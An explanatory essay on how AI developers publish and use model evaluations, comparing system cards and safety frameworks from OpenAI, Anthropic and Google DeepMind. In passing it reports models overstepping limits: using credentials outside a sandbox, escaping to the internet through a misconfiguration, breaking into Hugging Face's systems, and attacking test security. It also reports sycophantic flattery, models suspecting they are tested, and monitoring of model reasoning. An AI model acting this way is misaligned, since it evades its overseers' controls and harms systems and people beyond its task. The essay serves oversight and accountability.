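# Whom published AI model evaluations serve: outside readers or the developer's own decisions

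## What do AI developers publish about their evaluations, and for whom?

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, evaluate them during training and again before release. They use the results for external reporting and internal management. In external reporting, a company gives results to outsiders such as customers, researchers, regulators, investors and journalists, mostly in documents that accompany a release. In internal management, its staff use the results to decide how to train the model further, which safeguards to add, whether employees may work with it, and whether to release it. A figure that suits one use may be poorly suited to the other, and a company that expects to publish a figure has reasons to want it to look good.

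Testers usually assemble a set of tasks or prompts, run the model on them through a test harness (the software, tools and settings used for the test) and score the answers by a fixed rule. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the model's full ability with better prompts, extra tools or repeated attempts. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes two examples from Anthropic's release of the model in November 2026. To measure what the model can do, Anthropic had it try to rediscover 1,829 software vulnerabilities that were already public, and it found 89.6% of them. To measure what the model tends to do, the company ran it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks had no solution inside the sandbox, and in 3.1% of the scenarios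 the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Tests of what a model can be made to do often rely on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round its safety training.

Each percentage depends on choices that a reader cannot see from the number, such as which version of the model was tested. Developers save snapshots of a model during training and may also have a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which can behave very differently. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the figures come from the final snapshot with its safeguards on, unless otherwise stated. Anthropic ran most of those evaluations itself.

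### Model cards, system cards and the rest

A model card is a short description of a trained model that includes its intended uses and test results. Anthropic's Transparency Hub has a similar summary table for Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026). The table describes the model and lists its release date, the kinds of input and output it handles, and an outline of its training. The row for benchmarked capabilities refers readers to a section of the system card and gives no scores.

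A system card is the longer report that a developer usually publishes with a release, covering the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. The Opus 5 card, dated July 24, 2026, lists contents through page 193. Its benchmarks for ordinary abilities, such as coding, mathematics and office work, begin on page 148. Earlier chapters cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, harmful requests, the model's conduct when it acts on a computer, its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) and its welfare.

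Much of that card applies Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's, CB-1, covers a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having that ability, so it screens requests with automatic classifiers, restricts who may bypass them, pays outsiders to find flaws, and guards the model against theft.

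A risk report covers the overall risk from a developer's models and practices, and need not coincide with a release. Anthropic published one in August 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites that report to explain why the company had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Developers can also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

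### How two pages became two hundred

The model card, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), is the oldest of these forms. Joy Buolamwini and other researchers had shown that commercial face recognition systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The documentation for such models, where there was any, gave users little help in judging whether a system suited their purpose. To address this, Mitchell and colleagues wanted every released model to come with a record of one to two pages, including test results broken down by group (age, sex, skin type) and by combinations of groups.

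"Model Cards for Model Reporting" named a wide readership for model cards, including organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, software developers building on it, policymakers, and people affected by the model's outputs, who might use the card to pursue remedies. It also included model developers, who could compare results with those of other models and "make decisions about training their own system". So the card had an engineering use from the start. The section on model details was not meant to force anyone to reveal private information or proprietary training methods.

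How well model cards reached these readers is less clear. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of some 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models. This is evidence that outsiders respond to documentation, but download counts don't measure whether anyone understood a warning. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's decisions.

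Meta introduced the term "system card" for something different. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) argued in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* for an overview of how a system's components interact, since a product usually combines several models with other software. The first example, described in Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a person's feed. Meta hoped that both experts and non-experts could follow it, but acknowledged that too much detail could help an attacker reverse-engineer the system.

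In March 2023 OpenAI also used the name "system card" for its report on the risks of GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, and what it had done about them before release. Most people now use the term in this sense, though developers' practices still vary. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as publishers of system cards; Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes", and Google has stayed with model cards for its Gemini and Gemma models, with separate safety documents and guides for developers. The documents also vary in length. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's "giant doorstops".

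### What developers say the results are for

Of the AI developers, OpenAI has said most plainly that its published evaluations serve both outside readers and its own decisions. In May 2025 it opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with its models' results on factual errors, harmful content and resistance to jailbreaks. The same evaluations appear in its system cards, and OpenAI wrote on the page that it uses them "internally as one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. OpenAI seems to have opened the page at least partly in response to outside criticism. Tom's Guide presented it as an answer to claims that OpenAI did not take safety seriously, and a CNBC report on NBC Miami noted that it followed complaints from industry experts that AI companies were putting products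 ahead of research. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, OpenAI called the contents a "snapshot" and referred readers to the system cards and other releases for more.

The nearest equivalent from Anthropic is a sentence in its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, where Anthropic wrote that it had deployed the model under a particular set of protections "informed by the testing described here". The Opus 5 card describes the process more fully. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots during training and bases its final determination on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. It then uses the evaluations in both the system card and the risk report.

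According to that account, for models that do not advance the frontier, Anthropic may leave out expensive studies that would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. These include uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Anthropic may also discuss in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary safeguards are already in place. Both choices are sensible for someone deciding on a release, but they leave fewer measurements for a researcher who wants to track a capability from one model to the next.

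Documentation can also have an internal purpose that has little to do with the figures it reports. Meta recalled that when Instagram introduced model cards, the primary goal was to create checks that made teams think about unintended consequences before a launch. On that account, part of the card's value came from requiring teams to fill it in, regardless of who read it later.

### Readers and their needs

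A company that buys access to a model wants to know whether it will work in a particular product, and at what cost. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software firm Red Hat, want a card to state which uses are out of scope, how accurate the system is on key topics and what its known weaknesses are, so that the buyer can decide where a person must check the output. They add that products are hard to compare without a common format. When Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2022), launched its "AI Service Cards", it said that customers had been asking for this kind of transparency. That is a vendor's account of its customers, but it is consistent with what Sidhpurwala and colleagues want as adopters.

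Researchers need the prompts, the harness, the number of attempts and the model version more than they need the score, because without these details they cannot repeat a test or tell a real gain from a change in procedure. Regular readers also look for differences from the previous card. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he has read so many of these documents that he now concentrates on what is new, and he goes through Anthropic's card section by section.

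A regulator mainly wants to know whether a model has become dangerous enough to call for action, based on evidence that outsiders could check and in terms that apply across companies. An investor reads the same result as a sign of lawsuits, lost customers or government intervention. When Anthropic registered to sell shares in October 2026, it devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risk factors. One threat to its business that the company listed, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, was that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. That gap is expected in a document meant to inform investors, but it shows how much the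 intended reader determines what a company includes.

Journalists need a number that fits in a sentence, preferably with a comparison. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled, and described the difference as a 10.2% relative increase. It could equally have described the difference as 8.3 percentage points, or as a cut of about 44% in the share of vulnerabilities missed, and each correct figure leaves quite a different impression. The article also usefully included a caveat that is harder to fit in a headline. The new models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, which Anthropic said makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

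A release manager, who recommends whether a model should ship or wait, needs different information. The results must cover the version about to ship and arrive while there is still time to make changes. The manager also wants to see the individual failures with a likely cause, and to know how many harmless requests a fix would wrongly block. Anthropic faced that last trade-off with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the company chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce its classifiers' false alarms. Making that choice requires knowing the rate of false alarms as well as the rate of successful jailbreaks.

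### One result, two figures

In a hypothetical evaluation, a developer gives a model 1,000 harmful prompts, and the model refuses 980. Of the 20 failures, 18 are in one language.

A reader comparing models can set the 98% beside a rival's score on the same test, but the figure is almost no use to the person who must fix the fault or delay the release. The breakdown by language helps that person look for the cause. The safety training may have had too few examples in the affected language, or the filter that screens requests may not recognise it.

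However, the breakdown also needs to include how many prompts were in that language. If 100 of the 1,000 prompts were, the model failed on 18% of them and on only 2 of the other 900 (about 0.2%), so it has a serious weakness in that language. If 900 were, the model failed on 2% of them and 2% of the rest, so the language doesn't explain the failures. In the first case, the overall score also depends on the mix of prompts. If half were in the weak language, the same model would score about 91%.

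In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reports that the model gave harmless responses to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5 did, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations, differences that an overall average would have hidden.

Outsiders can need the breakdown too. In the invented case, a buyer whose customers speak the weak language needs it badly, and so do those customers. Mitchell and colleagues asked for results by group for a similar reason.

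Suppose now that the developer sees the breakdown, delays the release, fixes all 18 failures and publishes a system card with a score of 99.8%. The company wrote the card for outsiders, who learn nothing from it about the delay, even though the test changed what the company did. Whether a developer wrote a document for outsiders is therefore a separate question from whether it used the figures inside. Readers can largely answer the first question from the document's date, language and comparisons. To answer the second, they need some record of a decision, which may be in papers the public never sees. In a safety update, OpenAI describes a Safety Advisory Group that reviews "model capability reports" and makes recommendations before a deployment, with company leaders making the final decision under the board's oversight.

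Developers occasionally publish evidence that evaluations influenced their own decisions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use of a new model inside the company revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Phrases such as "informed by the testing" and "one part of our decision-making" are weaker evidence because they do not identify any result that, if different, would have changed the decision.

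## Which of a developer's own decisions depend on evaluation results?

Evaluation results most directly affect a developer's decisions about whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards and whether those safeguards are good enough for release. They also affect how a developer trains a model and lets its staff use it, although security incidents contributed at least as much as test scores to OpenAI's best-documented training pauses in 2026. Even where a developer has a written threshold, a score alone may not show whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that stronger ones were unnecessary. OpenAI relied on expert assessments as well as benchmarks when it gave GPT-6 Astra its highest danger rating in September 2026.

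### During training

Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that companies are investing in tests they can run throughout development instead of relying on a final check before launch. The researchers training the model can then correct a weakness while training continues. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes improving the company's reward models, which score a model's behaviour during reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), so that they better detect and discourage unsafe behaviour.

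Some outside testing also serves a developer's own researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent evaluators in November 2026. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse models during training runs to help with debugging and alignment. OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for that work, though Goodfire will also publish its findings.

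A developer can also make a training run wait for test results. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale to see how they behaved. It restarted the run on August 28. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it did so because new safety and security requirements were in place, and it cited no score that the models had to reach first.

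Incidents have stopped training more abruptly. On September 20, an OpenAI model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In less clear-cut cases, when OpenAI's automated monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, safety, security and research staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

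Evaluations may get a more formal role at this stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September incident, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI was still writing the framework that would codify the practice.

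A pause in development is weak evidence that a test result changed anything, unless the company explains the connection. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new models (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data) by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. That statement leaves open whether an evaluation influenced the decision.

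### Use inside the company

Employees often work with a model before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. The model stays in a sandbox during research. During internal deployment, employees can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure.

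Which test results are useful depends on that access. A sealed sandbox limits the damage a badly behaved model can do, so at first OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring. For internal deployment, it needs more evidence that the model respects restrictions. It also evaluates whether monitors can reliably spot mistakes or unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. A model that intends to cheat is easier to supervise if it writes that intention down.

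It is less clear who looks at these results. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of a board committee. This wording doesn't specify which decisions about internal use the group reviews. The company's pause of a long-running model, described earlier, shows that evidence from this stage can change what staff are allowed to do, although that evidence came from use, not a test.

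### From test to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the fullest account of how a developer decides what to do with a single model. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

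OpenAI begins with automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance a level of performance that would indicate the model may have reached a threshold. Testers try to match what a capable attacker could get out of the model, so they use the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way to bring them out.

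Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of company leaders. If the scores stay below the chosen levels, the group may conclude that the model has not crossed a threshold. If they don't, the group can find that the model has crossed one, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert testers, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. The group uses "holistic judgment", including a view on how sound the tests were, so a high score alone does not decide the outcome.

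A second document, OpenAI's Safeguards Report, lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the risk that remains. After reading both reports, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, request more testing of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower conditions of release.

OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members and may decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Evaluators can formally present evidence to the people in charge but cannot veto their decisions.

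This is version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a revision since August 2026. It promised on August 18 to "evolve" the framework, but in its September posts on Astra it still applied the existing Critical threshold. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is a separate document on how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the EU. When it published that document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company has since added safety cases and stage-by-stage reviews in practice, so the 2025 text no longer describes the whole process.

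OpenAI sometimes chooses safeguards before it has evaluation results. In *Strengthening cyber resilience* (Coulton, OpenAI, December 10, 2025), the company said it was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach" High capability in cybersecurity. Under that assumption, a low capability score changes little. Tests of the safeguards matter more, because they show whether the safeguards would work if a model did reach that level.

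### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version effective May 14, put a heavier burden on anyone who wanted to keep the existing safeguards. It grouped protections into AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards. At the time, all of Anthropic's models met ASL-2. ASL-3 required safeguards that would withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security strong enough to stop attackers without state backing from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

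Testing began with a preliminary assessment of whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo full testing. A model qualified if automated tests in risky areas showed a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods), or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had built up. A model that met neither condition needed no further tests unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, ordered full testing.

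In the full assessment, Anthropic asked whether the model was unlikely to reach a threshold, even with foreseeable improvements after training. If it could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, apply ASL-3 protections, and assess the model further to confirm that it did not need ASL-4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

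Inconclusive evidence therefore led to stronger safeguards by default under Anthropic's policy, whereas under OpenAI's framework it goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for more research or make a judgement. OpenAI can still be cautious, as its planning assumption for cybersecurity shows, but its caution depends more on its leaders' decisions.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar thresholds, called critical capability levels. As updated in 2025, it provides for early-warning tests with alert levels below the thresholds, so that staff have time to respond. If a model reaches a threshold, the company prepares a safety case, which a corporate governance body must find adequate before the model's general release. Google also runs automated safety tests and has specialist teams try to break the model's safeguards. Kumari notes that Google's Gemini documentation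 reports content safety separately from advanced capabilities. The people who assess whether a model produces offensive text may therefore use different results from those who decide whether it is too dangerous to release.

### After release

Developers have less definite rules for withdrawing a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company may reassess risk after deployment, using monitoring and investigations of serious incidents as well as evaluations. Its *Preparedness Framework* calls for a review if there is reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working as expected. It does not specify a test result that would require OpenAI to withdraw a released model.

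In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of release because the update flattered users excessively. By the company's own account, its tests before release and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' doubts, which proved correct after launch. A developer that relies only on its existing tests can miss a fault they don't measure, even if every result is accurate.

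### Anthropic activates ASL-3

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, resembled the CB-1 threshold that Anthropic applied to Opus 5 but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

The tests covered dangerous biological knowledge and practical tasks. In one test, an uplift trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with help from Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Those with help from Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released the same day, scored about 1.7 times as high.

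Neither figure measures how many people could carry out such a plan, since someone with a better plan may still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic therefore said that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It could no longer clearly rule this out, though it had done so for every earlier model. Under Anthropic's policy, that finding required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

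Anthropic added classifiers that screened conversations for help with these weapons, and tightened the security around the model's weights. It had prepared these protections in advance and could launch the model with them in place, so the finding didn't delay the release. Anthropic also concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4.

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, so two models released on the same day with different results received different protections. This is much better evidence that the results mattered than a statement that testing had "informed" a release. The comparison is imperfect because Opus 4 was the larger model, and Anthropic probably expected it to need more protection before the last tests were in. But Anthropic followed a policy that had stated beforehand what it must do if it couldn't rule out the danger.

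### OpenAI names GPT-6 Astra a Critical model

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had come to this view the night before, based on several days of preliminary evaluations and expert assessments. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

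By September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. One piece of evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the test material in training, so it built a newer test from 20 severe, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra ran code of its own choosing far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days) outside the test.

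Even with fresh material, a test built on known flaws sets an easier task than the threshold describes. The expert-led assessments came closer to the threshold's description. In these, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. It also linked several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

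These findings are serious, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels", and the published examples concern only a browser and an operating system, so someone had to judge that success there would carry over to other targets. OpenAI wrote that "all together" its investigation led to its conclusion, which fits the framework's reliance on holistic judgement. The benchmarks showed how much Astra had improved on Sol, and the experts' results made it plausible that this improvement amounted to a Critical capability.

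OpenAI's announcements do not name the person or body that made the designation. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have reviewed the evidence and the chief executive or a delegate should have taken the final decision. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind this process, in July, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that the company says the team remains.

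OpenAI needed a different set of results, about safeguards, to decide whether it could release the model. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. The test gave a model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

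OpenAI judged from this and other evidence that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The figures are better evidence that the safeguards improved than that they are sufficient. Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the jailbreak requests, and OpenAI was relying on classifiers, account checks and monitoring to catch such requests. It did not state what refusal rate would have been too low. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, initially limiting the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It planned to widen access for defensive work later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

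The framework set a stricter rule for development than OpenAI seems to have followed. It required OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical threshold until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework described controls only for High models, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached Critical. In August, the company instead paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new controls and let other work continue. At that point, though, it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and by September 1 it had described the safeguards it thought a Critical model needed. But because OpenAI had not published a Critical standard beforehand, outsiders could not check whether those safeguards met one.

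The August 7 finding that Astra might be Critical changed some of OpenAI's practices. The company already monitored reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI says that after the finding, it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It also cited the finding as its reason for requiring the strictest security for work involving Astra. OpenAI stated the result, its date and each change it led to, so readers can see what would probably have been different without it.

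It is harder to tell what caused the two-week pause in training that OpenAI announced on August 18. The company first presented it as a response to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. In its September account, it wrote that it had paused after the incident to strengthen its training systems. The evaluations may have made the pause longer or easier to justify, but the incident alone could have caused it.

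## How much of the evidence behind a decision does the published report show?

A system card usually includes many of the scores a developer used to decide on a release, but seldom enough information to show why those scores led to that decision. In the 2025 reports that researchers have examined most closely, developers wrote little about how they had brought out a model's full ability, and less about what result would have changed their minds. Some later reports are better on the second point. The largest gap is in evidence about models that are never released, because developers normally publish a report only with a release. For example, a newspaper broke the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of its test results.

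### Tests and results left out

A developer can mention a test without giving its result. When Google DeepMind reported on weapons-related dangers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, it mentioned open-ended red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out harmful abilities without a fixed list of questions, but it gave results only for six multiple-choice tests. Zach Stein-Perlman pointed this out in June 2025 in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

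He found a similar omission in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic named two groups of network-attack exercises as its key indicators of catastrophic cyber risk. For one group, it reported that Opus 4 solved the only easy exercise and one of three medium ones. For the other, which used three simulated networks, it reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all three. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them, so Opus 4 must have done well, but readers could not tell whether it passed the third.

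Outsiders can find signs of these omissions, but not of a test that a developer ran and never mentioned. Studies that grade published reports therefore can't measure how often developers leave out tests this way. When Anthropic skips expensive studies for some models, the people deciding on the release don't have the results either, because nobody ran the tests.

### How the developer ran its tests

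Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, measured how much developers explain about their methods. They graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know to interpret a chemical or biological benchmark. The checklist includes the number of questions, scoring method, model version, elicitation and comparison with human experts. For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the report separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

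At least one developer met 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part, but no developer met that many on any one test. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test of o3 on laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test of Opus 4, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These counts also include partly met criteria. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the counts probably overstate how much the industry as a whole disclosed.

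The format of a test can change what a score seems to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as its earlier model o1. It used a version in which each question has one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer. SecureBio found that o3 scored 44% on that version and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used before that recommendation was published, so it was hardly concealing anything. But a reader who relied on the tie would have concluded that OpenAI's models had stopped getting better at virology.

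None of the three developers described its elicitation in full, which matters a great deal when a developer uses a low score as evidence of safety. Stein-Perlman's examples show how much elicitation can affect a score. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic obtained a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, had earlier obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic said its figures were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why.

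Meta's case was more extreme. When other researchers repeated some of its cyber tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. AI Lab Watch acknowledges that Meta was right to conclude that its model did not have dangerous cyber abilities, but the tests could not support that conclusion.

A reported score also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. If a model solves a task on 10% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of solving the task at least once in ten tries. A developer could report either figure. The higher one is more relevant if an attacker can try repeatedly and recognise a success, and the lower one is more relevant if a single failure would expose the attacker. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several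 attempts and got about 0.72.

Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked his examples of poor elicitation because the public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. His examples show that a published score can fall far below a model's real ability, but not how often this happens.

Reports by outside evaluators also leave out details. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. It scored each report on nine points from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive), and the average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on what the evaluators had tested (1.25) and on the limitations of the work (1.30), but much worse on how much of the system the evaluators could examine and how much time and computing power they had (0.35 for access and resources).

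The lowest average, 0.15, was for what Staufer and colleagues call integrity, meaning how the evaluators were chosen and paid. All seven reports by outside evaluators, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, scored zero on it. Readers who turn to outside evaluators for an independent view would particularly want this information. The scores measure only how thoroughly the reports described the work, so a careful evaluation with a thin write-up would still score badly.

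Disclosure has not improved steadily since then. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers rate AI companies on how much they disclose about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the drop is because the researchers made their criteria stricter in between. The index also covers much besides evaluations, including training data and computing power.

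### From a score to a conclusion

Even a complete set of scores would not explain a decision unless the developer also explained what the scores meant. In its report on o3, for example, OpenAI wrote that several biology evaluations put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have made them High under its framework. It published the results of four tests. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was nearing saturation, where a test is too easy to distinguish between strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts.

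OpenAI may have had a good reason to conclude that o3 was still below the threshold, since a model can answer questions about failed experiments and still be unable to help a novice complete an experiment. But OpenAI didn't make that argument in the report or say what scores would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

Google DeepMind gave readers even less information about Gemini 2.5 Pro, comparing it only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test, which favours the model in that comparison. The company had concluded that Gemini did not yet "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key bottlenecks in making such weapons. A model that beats experts on multiple-choice questions could still fall short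 in this way, but readers would need to know why.

Readers also had little basis for checking Anthropic's decision to release Claude Sonnet 4 with weaker protections than Opus 4. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but that doesn't show it was safe with weaker protections. When discussing an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had also said it no longer considered one biology benchmark valid for ruling out danger. In its report on the Claude 4 models, it wrote only that they scored below the threshold on that benchmark and didn't mention its earlier view.

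STREAM asks developers to state concretely what evidence would overturn their conclusions. None of the three did.

Parts of this criticism are now out of date. OpenAI treats its current models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, as High in biology and chemistry, so its safeguards no longer depend on a claim that the models fall below that level. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also separates the evaluations used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments". Readers of the 2025 reports often had to guess which tests were the basis for the conclusion.

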